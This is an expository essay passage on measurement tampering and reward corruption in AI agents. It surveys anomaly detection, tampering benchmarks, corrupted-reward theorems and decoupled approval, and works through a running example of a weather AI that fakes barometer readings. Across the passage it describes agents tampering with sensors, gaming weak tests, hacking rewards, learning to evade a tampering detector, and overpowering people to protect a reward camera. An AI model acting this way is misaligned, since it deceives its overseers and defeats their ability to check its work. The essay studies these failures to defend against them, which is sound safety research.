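A real predictor would have many reasons for its forecasts, and some of them might be bad. Christiano therefore asks the designers for a number ε that is larger than the share of trusted cases in which the appearance has a bad cause. In the simplest version, each reason k accounts for a separate share p_k of the good-looking cases. A set of reasons S is "plausibly good" if it explains nearly all of them:

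$$\sum_{k\in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_k p_k$$

The procedure flags a new case if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

Suppose that cold air caused 90% of the high readings in the weather team's trusted cases, sinking air caused 9.5%, and a stuck needle caused 0.5%. The verdicts depend on ε:

| ε | Reasons that a plausibly good set may leave out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | The stuck needle passes as normal |
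| 1% | Stuck needle | Only the stuck needle raises a flag |
| 10% | Stuck needle or sinking air | Some ordinary weather raises a flag too |

The trusted cases can include some tampering, but the designers need a reliable upper limit on how much. That limit must be smaller than the share of trusted cases that each legitimate mechanism they want to keep accounts for.

### A cold front, a dome and a sunshade

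Now suppose that every high reading in the trusted cases came after a mass of cold air moved in from the north. The AI proposes two new plans, each of which would raise the readings to 1,030 hectopascals. One would put domes over the barometers, and the other would launch mirrors to shade the whole country. The shaded air would cool and contract, more air would flow in at high altitude, and the pressure would rise everywhere. The designers would welcome the mirrors, but no high reading has ever come about that way, so the plan is as unusual as the domes.

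A commenter called Vaniver, replying to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (paulfchristiano, 2022), thought this was typical of the important cases. People want advanced AI to do things like cure a cancer that nobody has cured. No trusted case contains a successful cure, so a real cure can't work for the normal reason. Christiano answered that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but could be healthy for a new one. Similarly, the barometers should read high because heavy air lies over the country, but the air may be heavy for a new reason.

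The answer helps only if something picks out the link in the chain up to which novelty is welcome. The trusted cases don't do this by themselves, because several descriptions of "the usual mechanism" fit all of them:

| Description of the usual mechanism | Cold front | Sunshade | Dome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air at high pressure surrounds the instrument | Usual | Usual | Usual |
| Cold, heavy air lies over the whole country | Usual | Usual | Unusual |
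| A mass of cold air has moved in from the north | Usual | Unusual | Unusual |

Only the middle description gives the results the designers want. A doctored barometer is unusual under all three descriptions, which fits the earlier finding that its classification stays the same when the model changes, while the dome's does not.

Even finer descriptions make the problem worse. Christiano imagines a predictor with a billion equally important reasons for expecting objects to stay where they are. If ε is one in a billion, the procedure can't distinguish any one of them from sensor tampering. If an explanation may instead select individual cases, some plausibly good explanation will cover any new case. The procedure therefore needs a restricted set of candidate explanations. Choosing that set resembles choosing the variables in a causal model, except that here the predictor's own structure is supposed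 to determine most of the choice.

Christiano accepts that the problem has no fix with only one sensor, since nothing distinguishes one part of the causal path from another. He suggests using two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the earliest point where their causal histories meet. The histories meet at the diamond being safe both when nobody tries to steal it and when the AI stops a thief in an ingenious new way, but not when a thief interferes with each sensor separately. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through the same idea in a simulated grid of cells, where a single moving pattern explains why two distant sensors fire in sequence.

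With barometers in two towns, the sunshade passes because heavy air over the country still explains both readings. Two domes fail because each reading has its own local cause and no heavy air connects them. But if both barometers stand under one dome, the air inside it is the common cause of their readings, just as the air inside the domes was the natural latent when domes covered all ten barometers. The method finds whatever the sensors have in common, so the designers must place the sensors so that they have the target in common. Christiano set this part of the plan aside until he had a more exact notion of explanation.

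### Whether mechanisms can be told apart

Even a sharp difference between two mechanisms may be impossible to detect in practice. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, one picks a random whole number a smaller than n and checks whether

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

which means that aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes. Most other numbers soon fail. For instance, 15 fails with a = 2, because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8. But Carmichael numbers aren't prime and still pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all happen to divide 560.

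Primes correspond to a safe diamond, and Carmichael numbers to a tampered camera. If an AI uses the Fermat test to search for a large prime with a property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers, it may return a Carmichael number. The difference between primes and Carmichael numbers is sharp and doesn't depend on who describes it, but the AI can't detect it with the Fermat test alone.

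Mathematicians didn't find tests that separate the two kinds of number until the 1970s, and nobody knows how to derive those tests automatically from the Fermat test. Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no efficient method could distinguish, but he gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would cover every possible circuit, so failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence for it, and counterexamples are hard to recognize without a definition of "distinct".

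If the claim is false, reading the predictor's internals wouldn't help either, because no efficient rule for sorting the cases would exist. Designers could still try to make tampering harder than the task. Christiano finds this plausible but is uneasy about depending on it, because only physical defences would then stop the most capable systems from tampering.

Ramana Kumar, the lead author of the REALab paper, raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's earlier post. He argued that the explanation is about the predictor, not about diamonds. It might refer to circuits that behave like a concept of lasting objects in the trusted cases, and the same circuits might still predict that the diamond will look safe after it is gone. Christiano replied that a single explanation that covers the trusted cases but not the new one is enough to flag the new case. He couldn't construct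 a case in which every adequate explanation covered both, and he tentatively believed none existed.

Kumar also suspected that the proposal was unfalsifiable, because if a predictor "knows" the diamond has gone, its usual explanation seems to have failed by definition. Christiano disagreed, arguing that once researchers have a working notion of explanation, they can apply it to models known to produce one behaviour in two different ways and see whether it distinguishes the two.

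### The measurement-tampering benchmarks

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic experiments of this kind in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, though with simpler tools than Christiano's explanations. They built four text datasets. Each text comes with an outcome, which the detector never sees during training, and several yes-or-no measurements of that outcome. In the trusted cases, the measurements always match the outcome. The untrusted cases include some in which every measurement is positive, called "real positives" if the outcome is good and "fake positives" if it is bad.

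In the first collection, each text is a short computer program that starts with a diamond object in a list. One part is written to protect the diamond and another to steal it. The program then prints the list's contents and the highest shine and the highest hardness of anything in the list. A rock as hard as a diamond can make the hardness measurement positive after the diamond is gone. Each version of this collection has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs for training, and a tenth of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

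The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements and then attached small classifiers, or probes, to its internal activity. The "dirtiness" probe comes closest to the view that whatever is unusual is tampering. They trained it to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, hoping that fakes would look stranger than new but real successes. To find signs of tampering, they trained another probe to pick out what is distinctive about cases where the measurements disagree, since partly successful tampering often causes such disagreement.

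The score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Collection | Outcome | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Diamond still in the list | Shine, hardness, printed contents | 0.93 for the evidence probe, 0.91 for the dirtiness probe |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The money is really in the bank | Three checks by an auditor | Evidence probe best, dirtiness probe somewhat worse |
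| Edited texts | A condition on the original text holds | Three features of the edited text | Evidence probe beats simple methods but stays well below the ceiling |
| Programming exercises | The program is correct | Results of test cases | No method clearly beats the simplest ones |

The 0.91 is evidence against the strongest version of the argument from novelty. The real positives in the untrusted set also contain actions that never occur in the trusted set, yet the dirtiness probe usually ranked them as less strange than the fakes. Roger and colleagues also used the scores to choose a cutoff that should let through 5% of the fakes, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. But unusualness alone was not the best guide to tampering. The evidence probe, which also relies on failed tampering attempts leaving traces, did better than the dirtiness probe on both the diamond programs and the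 stories.

Several features of the experiments limit what they can show about the concept. Roger and colleagues excluded from the evaluation any program in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. They did this for a practical reason, since either a detector of diamonds or a detector of tampering could remove the incentive to tamper. But the two detectors would give different answers on the excluded programs, so the scores can't show which kind of detector the probes are. Disguising the programs' vocabulary hardly changed the results, which suggests that the models relied more on patterns in the data than on what the code did. The researchers also describe the best scores on the diamond programs inconsistently, in one place as far from the ceiling and in another as close to it.

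The programming exercises also include a different kind of failure. For example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first, yet it passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. This is gaming, not tampering, because the only problem with the tests is that there are too few. The methods may have failed here partly because passing a weak test involves no unusual mechanism, although Roger and colleagues mostly blame the models' poor ability to predict the test results. The models scored 0.77 at predicting individual results, against 0.97 for the diamond programs.

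Later experiments have also had mixed results. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, reports new detectors that trace how parts of a network contribute to its output. None consistently beat simpler methods that use only the network's activity. Detection worked better on whole batches of cases than on single cases, which is a problem for a test meant to classify a single act. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* compares many detectors and finds that some detect anomalies very well, but only on some tasks.

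These detectors look for signs of an unusual mechanism without explaining the usual one. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* named the search for explanations as the plan's main technical risk. By 2025, according to the center's *Competing with sampling*, it had turned to the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports a method that does this for the average output of one simple type of network, which is still far from explaining what caused a particular reading.

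### Who chooses the trusted cases

The people who assemble the trusted cases have to distinguish the world from its measurement, even though the procedure itself does not. For the programming exercises, Roger and colleagues used functions of four lines or fewer as trusted cases and discarded any that passed some tests but were wrong. They could do this because they already knew which functions were correct. The weather team would likewise have to recognize domes to keep them out of its trusted cases. If domes had produced 2% of the trusted readings without anyone noticing, and the team had set ε at 1%, the procedure would accept domes as normal.

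The choice of trusted cases also depends on purpose. The operator of the pressurized test chamber would fill the trusted set with readings that a pump produced. If the same AI then built the same dome, the procedure would find nothing unusual. So the proposal still needs a boundary, and the choice of trusted cases, sensors and permitted explanations now sets it.

This approach is still useful, because people can often recognize clear cases of something they can't define. It also helps with conditions that nobody thought to list, such as the assistant's enlarged text obscuring parts of a survey. If users in the trusted cases gave good ratings after reading the whole survey, a good rating from someone who missed half the questions would have an unusual cause, and the procedure could flag it even though nobody had listed that condition. But it might also flag a legitimate rating from a user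 who, for the first time, had the survey read aloud.

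## Whether feedback can teach an agent the difference

The people who assemble trusted cases know which readings were accurate, but a learner usually has only a history of its own actions, observations and rewards. If the barometers worked on every day of training, that history contains no case in which a reading differed from the actual air pressure. The agent then could not find out where the boundary between the atmosphere and its measurement lies, even if the boundary were sharp and every engineer put it in the same place.

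### A thousand days of honest readings

Suppose the weather AI considers three hypotheses about what its reward depends on. Under the pressure hypothesis, the reward depends on atmospheric pressure. Under the register hypothesis, it depends on the number in the register, however the number got there. Under the delivery hypothesis, it depends on whatever number reaches the learner, by any route. The AI initially gives these hypotheses weights of 3, 1 and 1.

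It then trains for 1,000 days on which the register always holds the true pressure. Each hypothesis allows for a 1% chance of a random error, so each gives every day's reward a probability of 0.99. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses gave to the data:

$$\frac{P(\text{pressure}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{register}\mid\text{data})} = \frac{3}{1}\times\frac{0.99^{1000}}{0.99^{1000}} = \frac{3}{1}$$

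The odds are exactly what they were before training, and another million such days would leave them there.

On day 1,001 every barometer sticks at a high reading while the pressure outside is low. If the engineers notice, they can disconnect the register and give the AI a low reward by hand. If they don't, the AI reads the register as usual and receives a high reward.

| Hypothesis | Weight before training | After 1,000 honest days | After the fault, low reward by hand | After the fault, high reward from the register |
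|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 3 | 3 | 297 | 3 |
| Register | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| Delivery | 1 | 1 | 99 | 99 |

Evidence from a single day can therefore distinguish hypotheses that a thousand days could not, but it can also lead the learner to the wrong conclusion. It favours the pressure hypothesis over the register hypothesis only if that day's reward bypasses the faulty channel. Even then, the odds between the pressure and delivery hypotheses stay at 3 to 1, because the number the engineers sent by hand also reached the learner.

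### The reward box

Armstrong describes the same problem with a box that takes in observations and puts out a voltage, which is the agent's reward. Let ρ_t be the function that the box computes at time t, and i_t its input. Nobody altered the box during training, so ρ_t always equalled the original function ρ₀. An agent could have learned to maximize either of two totals:

$$\sum_t \rho_0(i_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t \rho_t(i_t)$$

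Both totals fit everything the agent has seen. They differ once the agent can open the box, because rewiring it raises the total on the right but not the one on the left. Designers who wanted the voltage to power a device would prefer the agent that learned the total on the right, so the data also do not determine the designers' purpose.

Armstrong considers several remedies. Designers could write the original function into the agent, which would make the box redundant. They could have the agent treat its training as information about what the box was for, in which case it might take the box apart to find out. Or they could unplug the box for a while and hand out the rewards themselves, as the engineers did on day 1,001. He adds that the agent should expect some noise in the signal, so that what it learns doesn't fit the physical box too closely.

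These remedies protect the box but not its input. An agent that maximizes ρ₀(i) still has a reason to control i, for example by building domes. The designers can try the same remedies one step earlier in the causal chain, by teaching the agent a function of the world that produced the input. But many such functions fit the training data, and Armstrong expects that the easiest one to learn just returns the physical input. He hopes that an agent could narrow the choice by asking people questions, such as whether it matters that a reward arrives as a letter three weeks late. He thinks people's answers about the features of ordinary things are more reliable in strange cases than their answers about values.

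### The message and its referent

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives the most general version of the argument. In its example, a box displays a number that correctly measures how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the display, and a program turns the number the camera records into the agent's reward. The reward equals the number on the box under the distal model, and the number the camera records under the proximal model.

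The agent can test the two models by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The program then gives a reward of 1, whatever the box displays, so the agent's records fit the proximal model better. The designers may protest that this reward was a mistake, but their protest would be another message for the agent to interpret. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". No observation can refute the hypothesis that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself.

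They derive the agent's behaviour from several assumptions. Four concern learning and planning:

- The agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes weighing the costs and benefits of experiments.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the distal model.
- Experiments that separate the models are cheap according to both.

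The argument that this motive makes an agent dangerous rests on two further assumptions. The first is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably carry out an intervention if no theoretical argument rules it out. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably defeat weaker agents that try to stop it. In a popular version of the argument published in The Decoder, the agent would want all the usable energy on Earth to protect its camera.

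The assumption about bias matters most for whether an agent can recover the boundary. Without it, an agent could favour the distal model so strongly that it never tries the sheet of paper. The assumption about planning covers more agents than it may seem to, including a game-playing agent that wants "success" for some further reason but works out what success is from the rewards it sees.

### What people labelled a bridge

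Demski's bridge-building system learns from labels instead of rewards. Designers can show it examples of camera tricks labeled "not a bridge". They can't anticipate every trick, but a model-based system might still reject new ones, since none of them puts a bridge over the river.

Under the rival hypothesis from *Stable Pointers to Value II*, "bridge" means whatever people labelled as a bridge in this system's training examples. No such training can rule it out, because it always fits the labels at least as well as the ordinary concept does. To refute it, the designers would need an example that they had labelled both as a bridge and as not a bridge.

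The hypothesis about labels can fit the data much better than "bridge" does. Suppose that people label 1,000 pictures and get 20 wrong. The hypothesis about labels fits all 1,000 labels, while "bridge" fits 980 and must treat the other 20 as random mistakes. If "bridge" allows for a 2% error rate, it gives the full set of labels a probability of about 2⁻¹⁴¹, whereas the hypothesis about labels gives them a probability of 1. The gap widens with more data at the same error rate.

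A commenter under the post found this frustrating because it seems that one should be able to point at some things and tell the machine to make more of them. The reply was that the intuition is appealing, but that fixing such failures seems to require changing the feedback loop. Demski's change is to have people judge imaginary bridges in worlds without labellers. This separates "bridge" from "what people recorded as a bridge". It would not separate "bridge" from "what people would call a bridge if asked", which he sets aside as a different hypothesis.

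### A theorem about corrupted rewards

Each of these arguments produces a rival hypothesis for one kind of set-up. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a general limit in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, every state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the reward the agent observes. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than a policy that knows which environment it is in.

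Let M be the set of environments that the agent might face, and suppose that M allows every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for any policy π, starting state s₀ and number of steps t,

$$\operatorname{Reg}(M,\pi,s_0,t)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\check\pi}\operatorname{Reg}(M,\check\pi,s_0,t)$$

where Reg is the regret in whichever environment is worst for the policy. In other words, even the best policy has a worst case at least half as bad as that of the worst policy.

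The proof pairs every environment with a mirror image in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function is C_s(1 − x) instead of C_s(x). The two changes cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both environments. But its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step, so a higher true reward in one means a lower true reward in the other.

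One of the paper's examples is a house robot that gets the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. Suppose that baking cakes also gives an observed reward of 1:

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward | True reward in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the robot spends a fraction x of its time baking, it loses 1 − x per step in one environment and x in the other. The larger of these losses is at least 1/2, while a robot that always picks the wrong activity loses 1 per step.

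Everitt and colleagues say the result isn't surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The result also describes the worst case, so a robot that has reason to believe water damages sensors and flour doesn't can expect to do better than the bound suggests. The theorem shows that this reason must come from somewhere other than the rewards.

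Designers might limit the corruption by guaranteeing that some states are safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that this isn't enough for an ordinary learner. In some environments, its average regret per step still approaches 1 − 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. With 25 states, that is 0.96 out of a possible 1. The result covers an agent that tries to maximize true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. If such an agent can't learn which states are corrupt, it settles on the observed value that seems to be the best sign of high true reward, and that value may come from a corrupt state.

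Quantilization, which means choosing at random among highly rated options, reduces the harm from corrupt rewards. In a small grid with one corrupt tile, a standard Q-learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 and earned a true reward of 0.01. A quantilizing agent observed about the same reward but earned a true reward of 0.77, although its results varied widely between runs. It did not learn which tile was corrupt, but it did better because it often settled on a good tile.

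### Decoupled feedback

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it. If the state corrupts the reward, the agent has no other information with which to correct the error. Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about a state or action from a source that the state or action can't influence. For example, the showering robot could ask a person in the kitchen how valuable it is to stand in the shower.

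Everitt and colleagues show the effect with two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt.

| Kind of feedback | Observed while in A | Observed while in B | True rewards of (A, B) that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A is worth 0 | B is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

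With decoupled feedback, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. A more general theorem applies when at most q states are corrupt. It shows that an agent that maximizes expected true reward will eventually have almost no regret per step if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states, most of which must then be uncorrupted. The theorem also requires that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

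Decoupling supplies the evidence that the weather AI lacked, but only because the designers have already specified something about where corruption can occur. They must know that a particular place is safe or have a reliable limit on the number of unsafe ones. Corruption must also depend on where the agent is, not on which state it asks about. Suppose the AI asks about the domes in one town from five other towns, with a limit of two corrupt places. If the AI has doctored the reports in two of the towns, a majority vote still gives the right answer. If it has threatened the official who compiles every town's reports, all five places are corrupt in the same way and the vote is worthless. Decoupling therefore starts from a rough boundary around the places that the agent can't corrupt and uses it to learn the rewards elsewhere.

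Some other sources of feedback are less decoupled than they look. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers what a person wants by watching what the person does. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that misperceives the person's actions in state B, so the person always seems to be trying to stay there. One hypothesis is that the person prefers B but can remain there only half the time. Another is that the person prefers A but can get there from B only half the time, and the agent misperceives the person's actions. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so an agent that considers faults unlikely will stay in B permanently, even if the person wants A.

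Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply decoupling to single actions. At each step the agent's policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one of them and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and it learns only from the rating. Suppose that the supervisor gives honest work a 1 and tampering a 0, and that tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives. An ordinary agent receives 1 for work and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose that a decoupled agent carries out each action half the time. The average corruption is 5 whichever action it asks about:

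$$\text{average rating of work} = 1 + 5 = 6, \qquad \text{average rating of tampering} = 0 + 5 = 5$$

The difference of 1 is the true difference, so the agent learns to work.

They tested this in REALab, where agents can alter their feedback by moving blocks. The results for some of the agents were:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | 78% | 1.0 |
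| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Learner rated on the action it carries out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Learner with decoupled ratings | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learner whose feedback bypasses the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance. A different decoupled algorithm tampered in 12% of episodes, compared with 26% for its ordinary counterpart. The learner in the third row also did well because it considered only the rating of its current action. It tampered when it happened to pass a block but had no reason to seek one out.

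The penalized agent illustrates Demski's worry about negative examples. Its tampering detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The decoupled agents did not learn what tampering is. The supervisor in these experiments did not try to penalize tampering, and the method works by removing the incentive to tamper, so Uesato and colleagues expect such agents not to pursue tampering, but not to actively avoid it either. The researchers also assumed accurate feedback, since the supervisor's ratings came from a network they had trained with access to the true rewards.

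The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. If the weather AI persuaded its supervisor that domes were an excellent idea, this would raise the ratings of domes but not of honest work. The method protects against tampering with how the supervisor's opinion is transmitted, provided that the agent cannot influence the opinion itself.

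### Simplicity

Scientists also face many hypotheses that fit their data, and they still learn from experience by preferring simple ones. An agent could do the same. "The pressure of the atmosphere" seems simpler than "the contents of a register in one machine", and a learner with a strong enough preference for simplicity might never give the register hypothesis much weight.

Cohen and colleagues assume an advanced agent won't have this kind of bias. One reason to agree with them is that simplicity depends on which concepts the learner already has. An agent has to model the register to predict its rewards accurately, and once it has that concept, it can refer to the register as briefly as to the pressure. The case for pressure is stronger if pressure is a natural latent that many parts of the world reveal, while the register's contents are a fact about one small object.

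A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's prior weight for every extra bit in its description. In the bridge example, the ordinary concept of a bridge would then need a description more than 141 bits shorter than its rival's to make up for the 20 mistaken labels. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the difference would have to be about 1,414 bits. It could be smaller if the learner could explain the mistakes, for instance by noticing that people mislabel pictures taken in fog. With perfect labels, any advantage would persist, because the data would never count against either hypothesis.

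### Demski and Turner

Turner holds that reward strengthens whatever processing came before it and need not become a goal, which challenges the starting point of these arguments. Dewey defined reinforcement learners as agents that act to maximize expected reward. Turner rejects that definition and guesses that nearly all of the paper's key claims are wrong. Demski concedes the point about definitions but still doubts that feedback can rule out an agent that wants reward.

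The two claims are compatible. If the designers score only behaviour, an agent that gathers diamonds for their own sake and one that gathers them for the reward receive the same scores, which supports Demski's doubt. But the scores don't determine which agent training will produce. In Turner's account, that depends on when the agent learns of the register. If it already values diamonds by then, it has no reason to hold the sheet of paper in front of the camera.

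A commenter in the forum thread *reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent* objects that reward can also strengthen general habits. Someone who enjoys a Hawaiian pizza at Domino's at six on a Saturday becomes more likely to do that again, but the experience also strengthens broader habits that include this one as a special case. A clever enough agent might likewise acquire an abstract habit of doing whatever leads to reward, and end up tampering. Turner's account holds only if the specific habit dominates the general one, and the argument from timing gives some reason to expect this early in training but less later.

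A related suggestion is that learners come to want whatever noticeable thing usually came just before the reward. For Turner's agent that would be a diamond. For the weather AI it might well be a high reading, since the reading comes between the atmosphere and the reward. The same learning process could lead one agent to value the target and another to value part of its measurement channel.

One can also object that many learners hold no hypotheses about reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a model-based agent as one that builds a predictive model of its world and also of its immediate and longer-term rewards. A simpler learner only adjusts the parameters θ of its policy:

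$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The reward r sets how strongly the update favours the action a just taken in state s, and α is a small constant. The rule doesn't represent where r came from. Such a learner doesn't weigh the distal model against the proximal one, so the argument of Cohen and colleagues doesn't apply to it directly.

The theorem on corrupted rewards applies even to a learner without hypotheses, because it covers every policy that responds to observed history, however that policy was produced. Two policies that behave identically in training may behave differently in cases that training never covered, so the ambiguity for such a learner is about how its policy generalizes, not what it believes. Training by the simple rule may also produce a system that models its rewards, as some language models appear to do when they reason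 about their graders.

### What trained systems have picked up

Experiments confirm that systems often learn something unintended when several goals fit their training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites two well-known cases. A game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin learned to run to the right through each level instead. A program meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray.

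Each system learned to value some feature of the world that had correlated with success, rather than the target or its own reward process. These cases support the claim that the data don't determine the goal, but give little support to the claim that agents usually learn the proximal model. Both systems were also much too limited to have any concept of a reward register, so these cases can't show what a system with that concept would learn.

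An observer who only watches such a system may not be able to tell what it has learned. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) worked through six typical questions about what drives an agent's behaviour and argued that analysts cannot answer any of them by observation alone. Analysts have to change something on purpose, for example by moving the coin.

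*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) brings such changes into training and calls a level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and the proxy favor different behavior there. If only one level in 10,000 is distinguishing, an agent that fails it completely loses almost no reward on average, so ordinary training hardly corrects the failure. But the agent's regret on that level is large, so training that concentrates on high-regret levels can find that level even if the designers don't know the proxy in advance.

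The method assumes that agents can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward there reliably favours the true goal. The second condition is reasonable for the coin, because a simulator can check whether the agent collected it wherever it lies. It is much harder to meet for tampering, because when the barometer readings don't match the atmospheric pressure, they can't be used to calculate the reward. The paper acknowledges that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases and leaves the problem to future work.

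A more recent paper, *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), treats the gap between proxy and target as a problem of generalization. It recommends testing a system on proxies held back from training, as well as on new examples of the old proxy. The weather team could train on barometers and test with readings from aircraft. An AI that had learned to build domes would fail this test, but it would pass if the team had held back only extra barometers and the domes covered those too.

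## What makes a signal stand for something distant

The weather team says the number in the AI's register stands for atmospheric pressure. The training data fit equally well with the claim that it stands for a barometer reading, so if the team is right, something other than the data must make it right. Philosophers of mind face the same question about perception. When someone looks at a tree, light travels from the tree to the eye, forms an image on the retina and sets off signals in the optic nerve, which produce a state in the brain. People take that state to be about the tree, but it is hard to explain why it isn't about the light or the retinal image. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, calls this the distality problem. "Distal" means far back along the causal chain, and "proximal" means close to the receiver.

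### Bacteria and a bar magnet

In his essay *Misrepresentation* (1986), the philosopher Fred Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that can't survive in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside them line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down to sediment that contains little oxygen. If an experimenter holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die.

The bacteria seem to have been wrong about where the oxygen is. But if their magnets indicate only the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets worked perfectly and the bacteria were unlucky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why evolution doesn't settle what the magnets indicate. Natural selection favoured magnets that indicated oxygen-free sediment, but they did this by indicating magnetic north, so selection favoured indicating both.

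A dome over a barometer is like the bar magnet. Suppose that the register holds 1,030 while the pressure of the atmosphere is 1,000, and that the AI has interfered at exactly one link of the chain. Whether the register is wrong depends on what it stands for:

| The register stands for | Dome over the barometer | Doctored barometer | False log entry | Overwritten register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure of the atmosphere | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
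| Pressure of the air at the barometer | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The barometer's reading | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The log entry | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Whatever number it holds | Right | Right | Right | Right |

With each step down the table, one more kind of interference stops producing an error. A theory that identified the correct row would therefore also establish which kinds of interference make a measurement false.

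### Correlation and dependence

The simplest theory is that a signal stands for whatever it carries information about. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defined a signal's informational content as the condition at its source on which the signal's properties lawfully depend. In a later version, a signal indicates a condition only if the condition holds and the signal makes it certain, provided the channel is working normally. When everything works, the register meets this test for every link, so correlation alone can't single out a row. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that newer, purely informational theories still place content at the wrong distance.

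Defining a signal's meaning by correlation also leaves no room for error. *Covariance II*, a discussion of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, describes what he called the crude causal theory, on which a mental symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes it. If a small fox sometimes causes Joan to think "cat", her thought must mean "cat or small fox", so she has made no mistake. By the same reasoning, once domes start to raise the register, a high number means "high pressure or a dome", and the more the AI tampers, the more its tampering becomes part of what the signal means.

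Fodor's own solution was to look at which causal links depend on which. A cow on a dark night may cause someone to think "horse", but only because horses cause that thought. If horses stopped causing it, cows would stop causing it too, but people who learned to recognize cows in the dark could still think "horse" when they saw a horse. Because the dependence runs only one way, the thought means "horse".

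This works less well along a single causal chain. The atmosphere affects the register only through the barometer's reading, so cutting the wire from the barometer ends the influence of both. Sealing the barometer in a jar ends only the atmosphere's influence, because the reading still moves the register. The dependence therefore seems to favour the reading over the atmosphere as what the register stands for. One can reply that if horses no longer looked like horses, people would eventually stop treating the old appearance as a sign of a horse, so the appearance matters only because horses do. The register has this kind of dependence only if somebody would rewire it after the barometer lost contact with the air. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, compares Fodor's dependencies with Dretske's appeal to learning and concludes that neither achieves what its inventor hoped.

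### Functions

Many philosophers try to explain what a signal stands for by its biological function. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. If a signal likewise has the function of corresponding to something, it can fail to do so and thus be in error.

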